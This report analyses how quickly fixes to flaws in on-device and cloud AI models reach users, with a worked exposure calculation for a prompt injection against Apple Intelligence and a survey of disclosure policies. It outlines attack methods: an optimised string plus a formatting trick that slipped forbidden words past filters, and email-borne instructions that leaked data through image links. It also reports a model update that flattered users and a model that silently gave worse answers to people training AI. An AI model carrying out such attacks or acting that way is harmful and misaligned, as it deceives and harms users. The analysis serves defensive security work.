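Manufacturers and carriers together took a median of 24 days to release an update, and a further 11 days passed before it showed up on people's phones. Those 11 days probably overstate how long users themselves delayed. People in the sample logged in about every six days on average, so some had the update for days before a login recorded it. Carriers also often released updates in batches, so some users had to wait for theirs.

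The carrier's share of the delay is harder to isolate, but comparing the same brand across carriers gives some idea of it. The median delay for Motorola phones was 10 days on T-Mobile and 37 on AT&T. The team also found that fixes for serious vulnerabilities didn't arrive any faster than fixes for minor ones, which is discouraging if we hope manufacturers will hurry urgent fixes.

Delays also occur before Google's bulletin appears. Many parts of a phone run on the chip maker's software, so the phone's manufacturer has to wait for the chip maker to produce a patch. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy, 2024) covered 3,676 vulnerabilities in phone chips and found that chip makers seldom produced patches within the customary 90 days. A single flaw often affected hundreds or thousands of phone models.

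Android's core, the kernel, comes from the Linux project, whose fixes are public as soon as its developers make them. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) traced a set of these fixes and found that they reached Google's shared Android code after a median of 21.5 days, or at least 71.4 days if cases still unpatched are included. In the eight cases where a fix reached Google's Pixel 9 and 10 phones during the study, the median was 181 days.

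| Part of the journey | Time taken | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker develops a patch | Seldom within 90 days | Klischies and colleagues |
| Linux fix reaches Google's shared Android code | Median 21.5 days | Shehada and Qian, 201 patched cases |
| Linux fix reaches Pixel phones' firmware | Median 181 days | Shehada and Qian, eight patched cases |
| Google's bulletin to manufacturer's firmware | About 24, 41 or 63 days, by type of support | Acar and colleagues, up to 2023 |
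| Google's bulletin to carrier's announcement | Median 24 days | Jones and colleagues, 2015–2019 |
| Carrier's announcement to the phone | Median 11 days | Jones and colleagues, 2019 |

These rows overlap and come from different years and phones, so they can't be added up. The measured delay depends heavily on the starting date. Acar and colleagues counted from Google's bulletin and found no delay for Pixel phones, while Shehada and Qian counted from the original Linux fix and found a delay of about six months. Eight cases is a very small sample, but apps that include another company's model have the same gap between the upstream fix and their own patch.

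The table also shows that most of the measured time on Android passes before users have an update to install, which suggests that they are not the main cause of delay.

### Devices that never get the update

Every adoption curve levels off before reaching 100%. According to TelemetryDeck, adoption of a major iOS version usually peaks at about 85%, just before the next one appears. In June 2026, 11% of recent iPhones still ran iOS 18 and 3% ran something older, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 adoption grows, but still lags slightly behind iOS 18* (2026).

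Some of these owners will update eventually, perhaps by skipping a version, but others can't. The share of devices on iOS 15 stayed at 0.2% from November to December 2026, while the shares on most other old versions shrank. Vaculík thinks people still on iOS 15 will probably have to buy a newer phone.

The problem is much larger on Android. Acar and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that more than a billion Android devices no longer received security patches. They also matched known vulnerabilities to phones by Android version and chip. They estimated that a phone averages 76 unpatched vulnerabilities within three months of its last update and 382 after two years. They didn't test individual phones, so some of these vulnerabilities may not be exploitable on a given model.

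Most of these old phones can't run a large AI model, so flaws in these models don't affect them. That will change as the first phones with on-device models get older. The average Samsung phone in the study received updates for 757 days, or just over two years. This is a lower limit because some of the phones were still receiving updates.

### What carries over to AI models

Phones that can run these models are newer than average, and newer phones update faster. In Apple's figures, update adoption was eight percentage points higher among recent iPhones than among all iPhones in February 2026, and seven points higher in June. The recent group includes the iPhone 14, which can't run Apple Intelligence, so adoption may be slightly higher still among phones that can. For an Apple model that arrives with a system update, the figures for recent iPhones are a better starting point than those for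 all iPhones.

They could still overstate how many phones have a model fix, and not only because the model files can arrive late. Apple also sends security fixes to people who stay on older systems. In October 2026 it released iOS 26.7.2 and 18.7.11 alongside iOS 27.2, MacRumors reported. But Apple's change log lists new on-device models only for versions 26.4 and 27. A phone on 26.7.2 may therefore have current security patches and an outdated AI model. If Apple had repaired a model flaw only in version 27, up to a third of all devices would have lacked the repair in early December simply because they were still on iOS 26. (The true share of vulnerable devices would be smaller, since some of them can't run the model.)

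Gemini Nano's weights don't depend on an Android system update, so fixes to them probably reach devices sooner than the measured delays imply. The firmware delays still apply if the fix is in a part of Android that only the manufacturer can update. They may also matter if a new model needs newer system software to run.

None of the datasets described here counts installed model versions, so they can't show how many Android phones have the latest Gemini Nano or how many iPhones have finished downloading a new Apple model. Apple's and TelemetryDeck's figures record the operating system, Intune's analysis also records the patch level, and the firmware studies record what manufacturers released. Estimates of how long a model fix takes to install therefore have to start from system updates, add time for the model download on Apple devices, and allow for much wider uncertainty for models that Google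 updates separately.

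## A worked example: the Apple Intelligence flaw of 2025–26

Among fixes to on-device models, the one with the best-documented dates addressed a prompt injection against Apple Intelligence. Researchers at RSAC, which runs a large security conference, reported the flaw to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple released protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026, 160 days after the report. RSAC published the details 16 days later, on 9 April, after Apple had reviewed the text.

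The average device went about 217 days without the fix, according to a rough estimate from these dates and TelemetryDeck's version counts. Nearly three-quarters of that time passed before the fix was available.

### The attack and the possible harm

The attack had to take over the model and get past Apple's safety filters on the model's input and output. The researchers took over the model with a computer-optimised string of characters that looks like gibberish to a person. They got past the filters with an old text-formatting trick that hid forbidden words from the filters but left them readable on the screen.

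RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes the test, which used 100 prompts. Each combined three randomly chosen parts: a task that an app might set, a sentence that the filters should block, and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The paragraph stood in for the innocent text that would surround a hidden instruction in a real email or web page. The attack succeeded 76% of the time. With 100 prompts, the true rate for this kind of attack is probably between about 67% and 83%.

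The same model had done well in an earlier outside test. *A First Look*, by the security company CyCraft, tested 196 ready-made prompt injections on a test version of macOS 26 in June 2025, and the model and its filters blocked 70.4% of them. On a separate set of jailbreaks they scored 99.5%, the best of any model compared. The two teams measured success differently, so their percentages aren't comparable. But a vendor that relied on the jailbreak score would not have expected what happened in October.

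RSAC's test measured only whether the model produced the forbidden sentence. The harm in practice would depend on the app. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* gives health data in a fitness app and family videos in an editing app as examples. An attacker could also try to get the model to send someone to a fake login page, an attack that needs no access to data.

RSAC had seen no sign of criminals using the attack, but that is mildly reassuring at best because hardly anyone could detect such use.

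RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people were already using apps that exposed them to the attack. The researchers counted App Store reviews and assumed that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one, a tenfold difference that could account for the whole range of the estimate. Many more people could have started using such an app, because at least 200 million devices could run Apple Intelligence by December 2025.

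### Calculating the exposure

Exposure per device is the share of devices without the fix, added up over all the days in question:

exposure per device = Σ (1 − F(t))

F(t) is the share of devices that have the fix on day t. Multiplying the result by the number of devices gives the total in device-days.

TelemetryDeck provides two points on the installation curve. iOS 26.4 was on over 55% of devices in the first half of May, so the calculation uses 55% on 8 May, 45 days after that version's release. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.5 and iPadOS 26.5* (2026) dates the next version to 11 May, and most protected devices are counted under iOS 26.5 from then on. Its share reached just under 80% before starting to fall at the end of July, so the second point is 80% on 22 July, 120 days after the iOS 26.4 release. The calculation joins the points with straight lines, so the average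 share over each stretch is halfway between the shares at its start and end.

1. Before the release, no device has the fix. This adds 160 × 100% = 160 days.
2. Over the next 45 days, the unprotected share falls from 100% to 45%, an average of 72.5%. This adds 45 × 0.725 = 32.6 days.
3. Over the following 75 days, it falls from 45% to 20%, an average of 32.5%. This adds 75 × 0.325 = 24.4 days.
4. Installation therefore contributes 32.6 + 24.4 = 57 days, and the total is 217.

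RSAC published on day 16. Assuming straight-line adoption, 19.6% of devices (55% × 16/45) had the fix by then, so about four in five were still unprotected. The unprotected share averaged 90.2% over those 16 days, which accounts for 14.4 of the 57 days. The other 42.6 days came after publication.

So the average device remained vulnerable for about 43 days after the flaw was published. For a million devices, that adds up to 43 million device-days of exposure after publication and 217 million in total.

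### How far off the estimate could be

Each of the two version shares counts a single version, so the share running that version or later is at least as high. If that share was 85% at day 120, the installation part falls by about two days.

The straight lines overstate adoption in the first few weeks. In an email that 9to5Mac (2022) published, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, explained that automatic installation starts one to four weeks after an update first becomes available. If only 20% of devices had iOS 26.4 by day 28, instead of the 34% on the line, the installation part would grow by about three days, and nearly nine in ten devices would have been unprotected when RSAC published.

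Two other counts fit the iPhone curve reasonably well. TelemetryDeck's *macOS Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026) puts macOS 26.4 at 46.75% of Macs at the end of April, about day 37, when the curve is at 45%. On day 75, when the curve is at 65%, Apple counted 79% of iPhones on some version of iOS 26, as MacRumors reported, and the share with the fix can't have been higher than that.

The calculation also stops at day 120, when a fifth of devices were still unprotected. TelemetryDeck's figures imply that roughly 12% still lacked the fix at the end of October. If the decline was steady, the months after day 120 add an average of about 16 unprotected days per device.

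However, many of these late devices were never vulnerable to this attack. TelemetryDeck's sample includes iPads and phones that can't run Apple Intelligence, as well as devices on iOS 18, which lacks the framework that lets other companies' apps call Apple's model. If we count only devices on iOS 26, and assume their share of the total was always 86.5%, as it was in early September, the fix had reached about 64% of them by day 45 and 92% by day 120. Installation then contributes about 47 days instead of 57.

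The same correction applies to the repair period. The 160 days are right for an iPhone that already had iOS 26 in mid-October 2025, but only about a third of devices did. Averaged over all devices, counting only their time on iOS 26, the repair period shrinks by roughly half, to about 80 days, and installation shrinks to about 41. These figures are rough, but the repair period is still about twice as long as installation.

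Late downloads of the model files would lengthen the installation part, but nobody outside Apple knows by how much.

### Which delay mattered more

The table shows what the exposure would be with a faster repair and with faster installation. In the fast-installation case, 90% of devices get the fix at a steady rate over seven days, and the remaining 10% still lack it at day 120. In every case, publication comes 16 days after the release.

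| Case | Before release | Release to publication | After publication | Total days per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 160 | 14 | 43 | 217 |
| Repair in 30 days | 30 | 14 | 43 | 87 |
| 90% install within a week | 160 | 5 | 10 | 175 |
| Both | 30 | 5 | 10 | 45 |

A 30-day repair would have cut the total by 60%, while fast installation would have cut it by only 19%. By this measure, Apple could have helped its users much more by finishing the repair sooner than by speeding up installation.

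But the total treats every day as equally dangerous, and a faster repair does nothing for the days after publication. Fast installation cuts those from 43 to 10. Suppose a day after publication is k times as dangerous as a day before it. The faster repair saves 130 days, all before publication. Fast installation saves 9.7 days before publication and 32.2 after it. The two are equally valuable when

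130 = 9.7 + 32.2k

which gives k = 3.7. So if publication makes an attack nearly four times as likely, or more, installation is the delay to work on. Nobody has measured k for this flaw. Where attackers would need months to find a trick on their own but could copy it in an afternoon, it could easily be higher than four. If they already knew the trick, it would be close to one. (Whether RSAC should have waited longer than 16 days is a separate matter, and depends partly on how much the details helped attackers.)

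It is unclear why the repair took 160 days. Apple released iOS 26.2 and 26.3 in the meantime, and a fairly simple filter rule could probably have caught the formatting trick. The optimised string is a harder problem and may have required new weights. Apple's developer change log lists the new on-device model for 26.4 under February 2026. If that model contained the fix, some form of it may have been ready weeks before the public release, and part of the 160 days may have been spent on testing.

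### Did the fix work?

Apple's public notes don't resolve this question. *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026) has dozens of entries, each with the affected component and usually the finder's name, but none for this flaw. It doesn't credit RSAC or its researchers, even in the long list of thanks at the end. The same is true of *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.4* (2026). Apple added several entries to both pages on 11 May, a month after RSAC published, so it could have added this one then.

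The notes for developers are no more help, because Apple's *macOS Tahoe 26.4 Release Notes* cover topics from printing to MIDI music connections but not the language model. The change log lists improved guardrails, but this doesn't point to a stricter filter, since Apple's stated aim was fewer mistaken blocks. Apple could still have made the filters stricter in some ways and looser in others.

The evidence that Apple fixed the flaw therefore comes from RSAC, which wrote that Apple "hardened the affected systems" and that the protections arrived with 26.4. The researchers had been in contact with Apple and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But they gave no success rate for the attack after the update, and AppleInsider noted that Apple hadn't publicly described its changes. heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* adds that Apple is said to have changed its cloud servers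 for Apple Intelligence, which isn't in RSAC's own posts.

Nobody seems to have published a retest. A fair one would need to run the original prompts on 26.3 and 26.4, then optimise a new string for 26.4 and test that too. The new string is needed because the researchers optimised theirs before Apple replaced the model, and such a string may stop working simply because the weights have changed. The new model could therefore block the old attack and be just as vulnerable to a freshly optimised one. The retest should also include harmless requests, because the developers in *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics* noticed extra refusals straight after this update. Those refusals might be a side effect of the fix, but there is no proof of a link.

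### Similar cases on Android and Windows

Comparable cases on other systems involve cloud models, or lack the dates needed to calculate exposure.

The closest Android case concerns Google's Gemini assistant, which runs in the cloud. SafeBreach, a security company, found that an attacker could hide instructions in message notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. According to The Hacker News (2026), SafeBreach reported the flaw on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed 89 days later, on 14 November, that improved classifiers had mitigated it. Users did not have to install an app update. SafeBreach did not publish *Gemini’s Secret Affair* until June 2026, more than six months after the confirmation.

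On 31 August 2025, the security company Varonis reported a way to steal data on Windows through Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Red Hot Cyber dates the fix to 13 January 2026, 135 days later. The flaw wasn't in Phi Silica.

*Living off the Local Model* (2026) studies how an attacker who has already broken into a computer could use Gemini Nano, the model built into Chrome. The intruder would be misusing the model rather than attacking its user, so it is not clear that changing the weights would be the right fix.

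On-device fixes may not be rare, even though few cases are known. A repair to Phi Silica could easily go unnoticed if its release notes were as brief as Microsoft's *KB5077534*. The Apple case would also have gone unnoticed if RSAC hadn't published its own account.

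## How much faster cloud models are fixed

Users of a cloud model have nothing to install, but they may still wait days or months for a flaw to be fixed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a bad ChatGPT update about five days after starting to release it. Microsoft took about eight months to finish fixing a flaw that Varonis reported in Copilot in December 2025, which is longer than Apple's 160-day repair.

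Running a model in the cloud removes most of the time needed to install a fix, but doesn't seem to make developing the fix much faster. The faster installation is still a big advantage, because users usually have the fix before anyone publishes the attack.

### Changing a model while people are using it

A cloud operator has the same choice of fixes as a phone vendor, from a filter rule to new weights, but needn't worry about download sizes or free space on users' devices. A careful release has four steps:

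1. Engineers make the change and test it on stored prompts, including the reported attack and many harmless requests.
2. They send a small share of live traffic to the changed version and compare its results with the old version's.
3. If the results look good, they raise that share until the new version handles everything.
4. They keep the old version ready and send traffic back to it if problems appear.

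The trial on live traffic is very good at catching over-refusal. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and sends 1% of them to a new filter. If the filter raises the refusal rate from 2% to 2.5%, the trial will produce about 2,500 refusals a day instead of 2,000. Chance alone would typically move that number by only about 45, so the problem would be obvious within hours. But if one request in 100,000 is an attack, the trial will contain only about one attack a day. That is too few to show whether the filter stops attacks, so engineers have to run the attacks themselves to find out.

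A trial also misses anything that nobody measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that led the model to flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The stored tests looked good, and the small group of users in the trial liked the new version. A few expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

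One probable cause was that the update's training rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The trial also relied partly on users' ratings, so it was likely to favor the behavior the training had encouraged.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see the problem, and late that night it changed the model's built-in instructions, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began returning everyone to the old version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. In a 29 April post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that free users already had the old version back and paid users were still waiting. Even a cloud fix may therefore reach some people hours before others.

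The bad update had spread just as quickly. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, so if all of them had the update for four days, the total exposure was 2 billion user-days. If OpenAI had instead begun rolling it out evenly over 30 days and reversed it after four, the exposure would have been about one-fifteenth as large, though with fewer users complaining, OpenAI might also have noticed the problem later. A phone vendor's staged release limits exposure in the same way, but the vendor usually can't take a bad model back from everyone in a day.

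### Cases with dates

The table separates repair time from install time. Repair times are ranges or estimates where only the month is known.

| Case | Reported | Fixed | Published | Repair time | Install time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, ChatGPT | No outside report; OpenAI saw the problem by 27 April 2025 | 27–29 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | About 2 days | None, but the rollback took a day |
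| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 3–5 months | None |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | By 18 September 2025 | About 7 weeks | None |
| Hidden instructions in notifications, Gemini | 17 August 2025 | By 14 November 2025 | June 2026 | Up to 89 days | None |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | January 2026 | 135 days | Unclear |
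| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Date not public | By 4 June 2026 | 4 June 2026 (notice), 15 June (details) | Unknown | None |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 230–260 days | None |
| Cyber jailbreak, Claude Fable 5 | By 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026, with the model off from 12 June | 12 June 2026 (outline) | About 3 weeks | None |

Of the slow repairs, the fix for EchoLeak has the fullest explanation. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, which can read a worker's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker could send an email containing instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, the assistant could read that email and put private data into the web address of an image. The image loaded automatically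 on the recipient's screen, which sent the data to the attacker.

The attack got past a prompt injection detector, a link filter and a restriction on image sources, so Microsoft had several things to repair. Aim Security, the start-up that found the flaw, reported it in January. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found more problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's technical chief, said the repair took unusually long partly because the right teams had to get involved and learn about a new kind of flaw.

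ShadowLeak was a similar attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that can search a user's Gmail account while it compiles a report. OpenAI fixed it in about seven weeks but didn't tell Radware, the security company that had reported it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* dates OpenAI's acknowledgement to 3 September, about a month after the fix. Hipolito (2025), in *ShadowLeak exploit exposes ChatGPT users to silent AI data theft*, reported the flaw on 18 September. An on-device vendor has to ship new files to fix a model, so outsiders can notice the change.

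The fix dates mark when each reported attack stopped working, but variants may keep working for longer. Radware confirmed that its attack failed after the fix but told SecurityWeek that a fairly large threat remained. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, within two months, according to a post published by the Cloud Security Alliance. Tests by the people who found the flaw suggested that Microsoft had mainly trained a filter to block their particular text, so a reworded attack might still work.

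CoSnitch, a flaw that let an attacker steal data from Copilot Personal if the user clicked a link, took the longest to fix. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) dates the report to December 2025 and the patches to 18 August 2026. Fame Systems, an IT company, mentions a quiet partial fix in February, which would have reduced the danger well before August, but no other account confirms it. Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything. It credits three people with finding the flaw: one from Varonis, one from Microsoft and one with no listed employer. If they worked separately, several people found at least part of the problem while the repair was under way, and an attacker could have found it too.

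The repair time for SearchLeak, which also stole data through a link, is unknown. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, describes the flaw as already fully mitigated but doesn't give the date of Varonis's report. The details came out 11 days later, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). Microsoft's notices for cloud flaws are clearly better than no notice, and adding the report date would let outsiders calculate how long customers were exposed.

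### How big the advantage is

Five of these cases are prompt injections with known report and fix dates: EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, the Gemini flaw, Reprompt and CoSnitch. Their median repair time is between 90 and 135 days. Apple's repair took 160 days, which is longer than the median but shorter than the repair for CoSnitch, and one on-device case is far too little evidence that on-device repairs are generally slower.

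The sample is also skewed. Three of the five cases involve Microsoft, and all five became public because security companies wrote about them. Vendors may fix easier flaws in a day without anyone hearing of it. They may also leave some reported flaws unfixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that, in Gleave's experience, AI labs listen to reports of jailbreaks but decide for themselves when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

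The effect of removing install time is easier to estimate. If Apple had needed the same 160 days to repair a cloud model, the average device would have gone without the fix for 160 days instead of 217, or about 26% less time. The 43 days of exposure after publication would have disappeared.

That second saving probably matters more than the first. Aim waited until Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak before publishing, so a reader who copied the attack would have found it blocked. Even if an on-device vendor finishes its fix before an attack is published, most of its users may still be unprotected on publication day.

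But a slow repair can cancel out the cloud's speed advantage. Copilot users went at least 230 days without a complete fix for CoSnitch, longer than the average device went without a fix in the Apple case.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

An operator can also protect users, or the public, by switching a model off. The largest recent example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and withdrew three days later because of a US government order.

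According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) attributes the controls to the Commerce Department. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

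The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the tests are right, the suspension prevented very little harm.

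During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and it sends all blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

So the operator could withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people at short notice and restore it with a new filter 19 days later. No vendor could do this with on-device files, because a phone that was offline, or whose owner had blocked updates, would keep running the model. That is a serious weakness if the model is dangerous, but it lets people keep working if the withdrawal is a mistake. The law firm Steptoe took the suspension as a warning to other firms not to rely on a single tool or model for anything critical.

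Smaller changes don't require such an interruption. When Fable 5 launched, it silently gave worse answers to people who wanted help with training advanced AI models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, after an outcry, Anthropic announced late the next day that it would openly switch those users to Opus 4.8 instead.

### Where cloud fixes arrive late

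Some cloud users do have an install time, although they may not know it.

**Pinned versions.** Developers often stay on a pinned version because they have tested their prompts on it and don't want its answers to change. Customers of an app pinned to an earlier version would not have received the flattering GPT-4o update. But if a repair exists only in newer weights, they won't get it until the developer switches versions. The operator can still put a new filter in front of the old version, and that fix may reach customers immediately.

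A developer can put off switching to a repaired model only until the operator retires the old one. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and Microsoft promised the same minimum for finished models on its Azure cloud. But the notice may come long after the repaired model is released. If an operator releases a repaired model in January and announces in October that it will retire the old one in December, a developer who waits until then leaves customers without the fix for 11 months. That is much longer than the average wait for an iPhone update, and the customers can't see the delay or do anything about it.

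**Copies on other companies' clouds.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it gave 1 July as the date for its own products and promised to restore access through the other three companies "as quickly as possible". GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the announcement that Wednesday also covered cloud services, so any delay may have been short. A customer who gets a model through another company should still ask who applies the filters and whether they change on the same day as in the developer's own products.

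A cloud assistant still needs software on the user's device to display its answers. In EchoLeak, that software completed the data theft by loading an image. Microsoft could fix the problem on its servers, but a repair that changes how an installed app handles images or links requires each user to update the app. A website is easier to fix because the browser normally fetches the new code when the page reloads.

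Reprompt is a possible example. It affected Copilot Personal, which Microsoft builds into Windows and its Edge browser. Red Hot Cyber reports that the fix went out through Patch Tuesday, Microsoft's monthly release of updates, which suggests that PCs had to install an update. Windows Central told readers that the flaw was patched as of 13 January and no longer posed any risk. If Red Hot Cyber is right, that was not yet true for anyone who had paused updates.

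### What on-device models offer in return

Developers can fix cloud models quickly partly because they can see what users do with them. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and block them. It acknowledges that this hurts its relationship with customers. A person who summarises medical letters with an on-device model can avoid handing over the letters, and may reasonably accept slower fixes in exchange.

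On-device models also work without a connection and keep working if the operator has an outage, goes out of business or receives a government order.

The behaviour of on-device models is stable between updates. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and ChatGPT's users had no way to stay on the old version. A phone's owner can postpone an update and keep a model that works well. App developers get less of this benefit, and some apps began refusing harmless topics after Apple's 26.4 update.

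How much these advantages are worth depends on the task. For proofreading a private letter, privacy matters a lot and a successful attack could do little harm. An assistant that reads messages from strangers and can send email is much better suited to the cloud, because a flaw could do serious harm and the operator can fix it for everyone at once.

### Sending risky requests to the server

A product that uses both on-device and cloud models can choose between them for each request. Google's hybrid service for Android apps turns to a cloud model when Gemini Nano is unavailable, and it could also take a request's risk into account. Anthropic's filters similarly divert some requests from one cloud model, Fable 5, to another, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also does this for biology questions, and accepts that it will frustrate legitimate users whose harmless questions go to the less capable model.

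For a phone assistant that handles email, the rules might look like this:

| Request | Usual place | While the on-device model has a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the owner's own text | Device | Device |
| Summarise an email from a stranger | Device | Server, if the owner has agreed |
| Read a stranger's email, then send a reply or open a link | Server, with the owner's confirmation | Server, with the owner's confirmation |
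| Any of these without a connection | Device, with no ability to act on the result | Own text only; summaries of strangers' emails off |

The vendor would have to build the switch into the phone before anyone reported a flaw. Changing the rule would then require a download of only a few kilobytes. A phone that checks for new settings every day would get the new rule within a day, compared with the 57-day average wait for installation in the Apple case. If the server model resisted the attack, the vendor could also change the rule before the repair was ready, which would protect users during part of the repair time.

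The drawback is mainly a loss of privacy. If a million phones each make ten requests a day and the new rule sends one request in twenty to the server, the server receives 500,000 extra prompts a day that people may have expected to stay on their phones. The vendor should ask users for permission in advance and offer to switch the feature off instead.

The rule should depend on facts that ordinary code can check, such as whether the sender is in the owner's contacts and whether the assistant can send anything. If the rule relies on a model to flag risky emails, an attacker can try to fool that model too. The vendor also has to test the reported attack on the server model before redirecting anyone to it, because the two models may share the flaw. If they do, a cloud assistant with access to years of email and files could leak much more than a summariser on a phone.

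## How long to withhold details when devices update slowly

RSAC published its attack on Apple Intelligence 16 days after Apple released the fix, when about four in five devices still lacked it. If the researchers had waited another month, more than half of devices would have had the fix. But researchers who always wait give vendors little reason to hurry, and someone else may discover the same flaw in the meantime.

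In 2026 several organisations shortened their disclosure windows, mainly because AI now helps attackers find flaws and reconstruct them from released fixes. This is a good reason to disclose ordinary coding errors sooner, but a weaker one for flaws in a model's weights, because new weights probably reveal less about a flaw than new code does. A few extra weeks of secrecy can therefore still protect people, provided the vendor can't extend them indefinitely.

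### The current time limits

The invented example followed Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which ended on 13 November 2026. Under that policy, a vendor that released its fix on day 47 could expect publication on day 77, and one that took until day 83 could expect it on day 113. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now publishes the details 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team makes exceptions if attackers are already using the flaw, the details are already public or the vendor asks for publication, and very rarely for a hard case such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

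In the invented example, the new rule moves publication from 9 June to 30 May. Phone B, which installs the fix on 21 June, is then exposed to a published attack for 22 days instead of 12. Under the 2028 limit, the details would come out on 31 March, 40 days before the vendor has a fix.

Anthropic has also shortened its disclosure window for flaws that its models find in other organisations' software. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, the window falls from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company can first publish a flaw as soon as a patch is out, but it usually withholds the full technical details until 30 days after the patch. It may withhold them for longer if the affected footprint is "unusually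 broad", which would seem to cover a model on hundreds of millions of phones.

Disclosure deadlines can slip. Anthropic was still holding some serious reports more than 90 days old, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that those flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

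OpenAI does not "commit to strict publication timelines" for flaws it finds in other companies' software (*Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, 2025). It usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without it if, for example, the vendor doesn't respond or attackers are already using the flaw. OpenAI explains in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it avoids fixed timelines because its models will probably find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix.

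OpenAI keeps reports of flaws in its own products private until a solution or sufficient mitigation "is in place", and then agrees on a timeline with the finder. For phones, "in place" could mean that the fix has been released or that most phones have installed it, which can be months later.

Two companies that specialise in the security of AI systems have their own rules. Under HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy*, the limit is 60 days, and the clock starts when HiddenLayer itself learns of the flaw. A vendor that receives the report a week later has only 53 days. (HiddenLayer asks people who find flaws in its own systems to give it at least 90.)

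Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is the only one of these policies with separate terms for model flaws. Mindgard accepts a filter or rewritten instructions as a fix, but may not accept them if simple rewording gets past them. If only retraining will fix the flaw, Mindgard takes that into account when a vendor asks for more time, provided the vendor protects users in the meantime with measures such as filters. The policy gives the basic deadline as 90 days in its introduction but 30 in its detailed timeline.

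The shortest limit on withholding details applies to two private mailing lists that warn the makers of Linux and similar operating systems about security flaws. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days from the message to the list, with fewer than seven preferred. Whoever finds a flaw should ideally contact the software's own developers first, so that a fix already exists when the 14 days begin.

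| Organisation | Clock starts | Details come out | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, old rule | Report to vendor | 30 days after a fix, or day 90 if there is none | 14 days to finish a nearly ready fix |
| Project Zero, new rule | Report to vendor | Day 90; later day 60, then day 30 | Rare exceptions |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | Report to vendor | Day 30 or 45, or at the patch if sooner; full details usually 30 days after the patch | 14 days if the vendor is making progress; more for hard cases |
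| OpenAI | No clock | Usually when the vendor agrees | Open-ended |
| HiddenLayer | HiddenLayer learns of the flaw | Day 60; day 45 if the vendor doesn't respond | 30 days in special cases |
| Mindgard | First report | Day 30 or day 90 | Up to 30 days, renewable |
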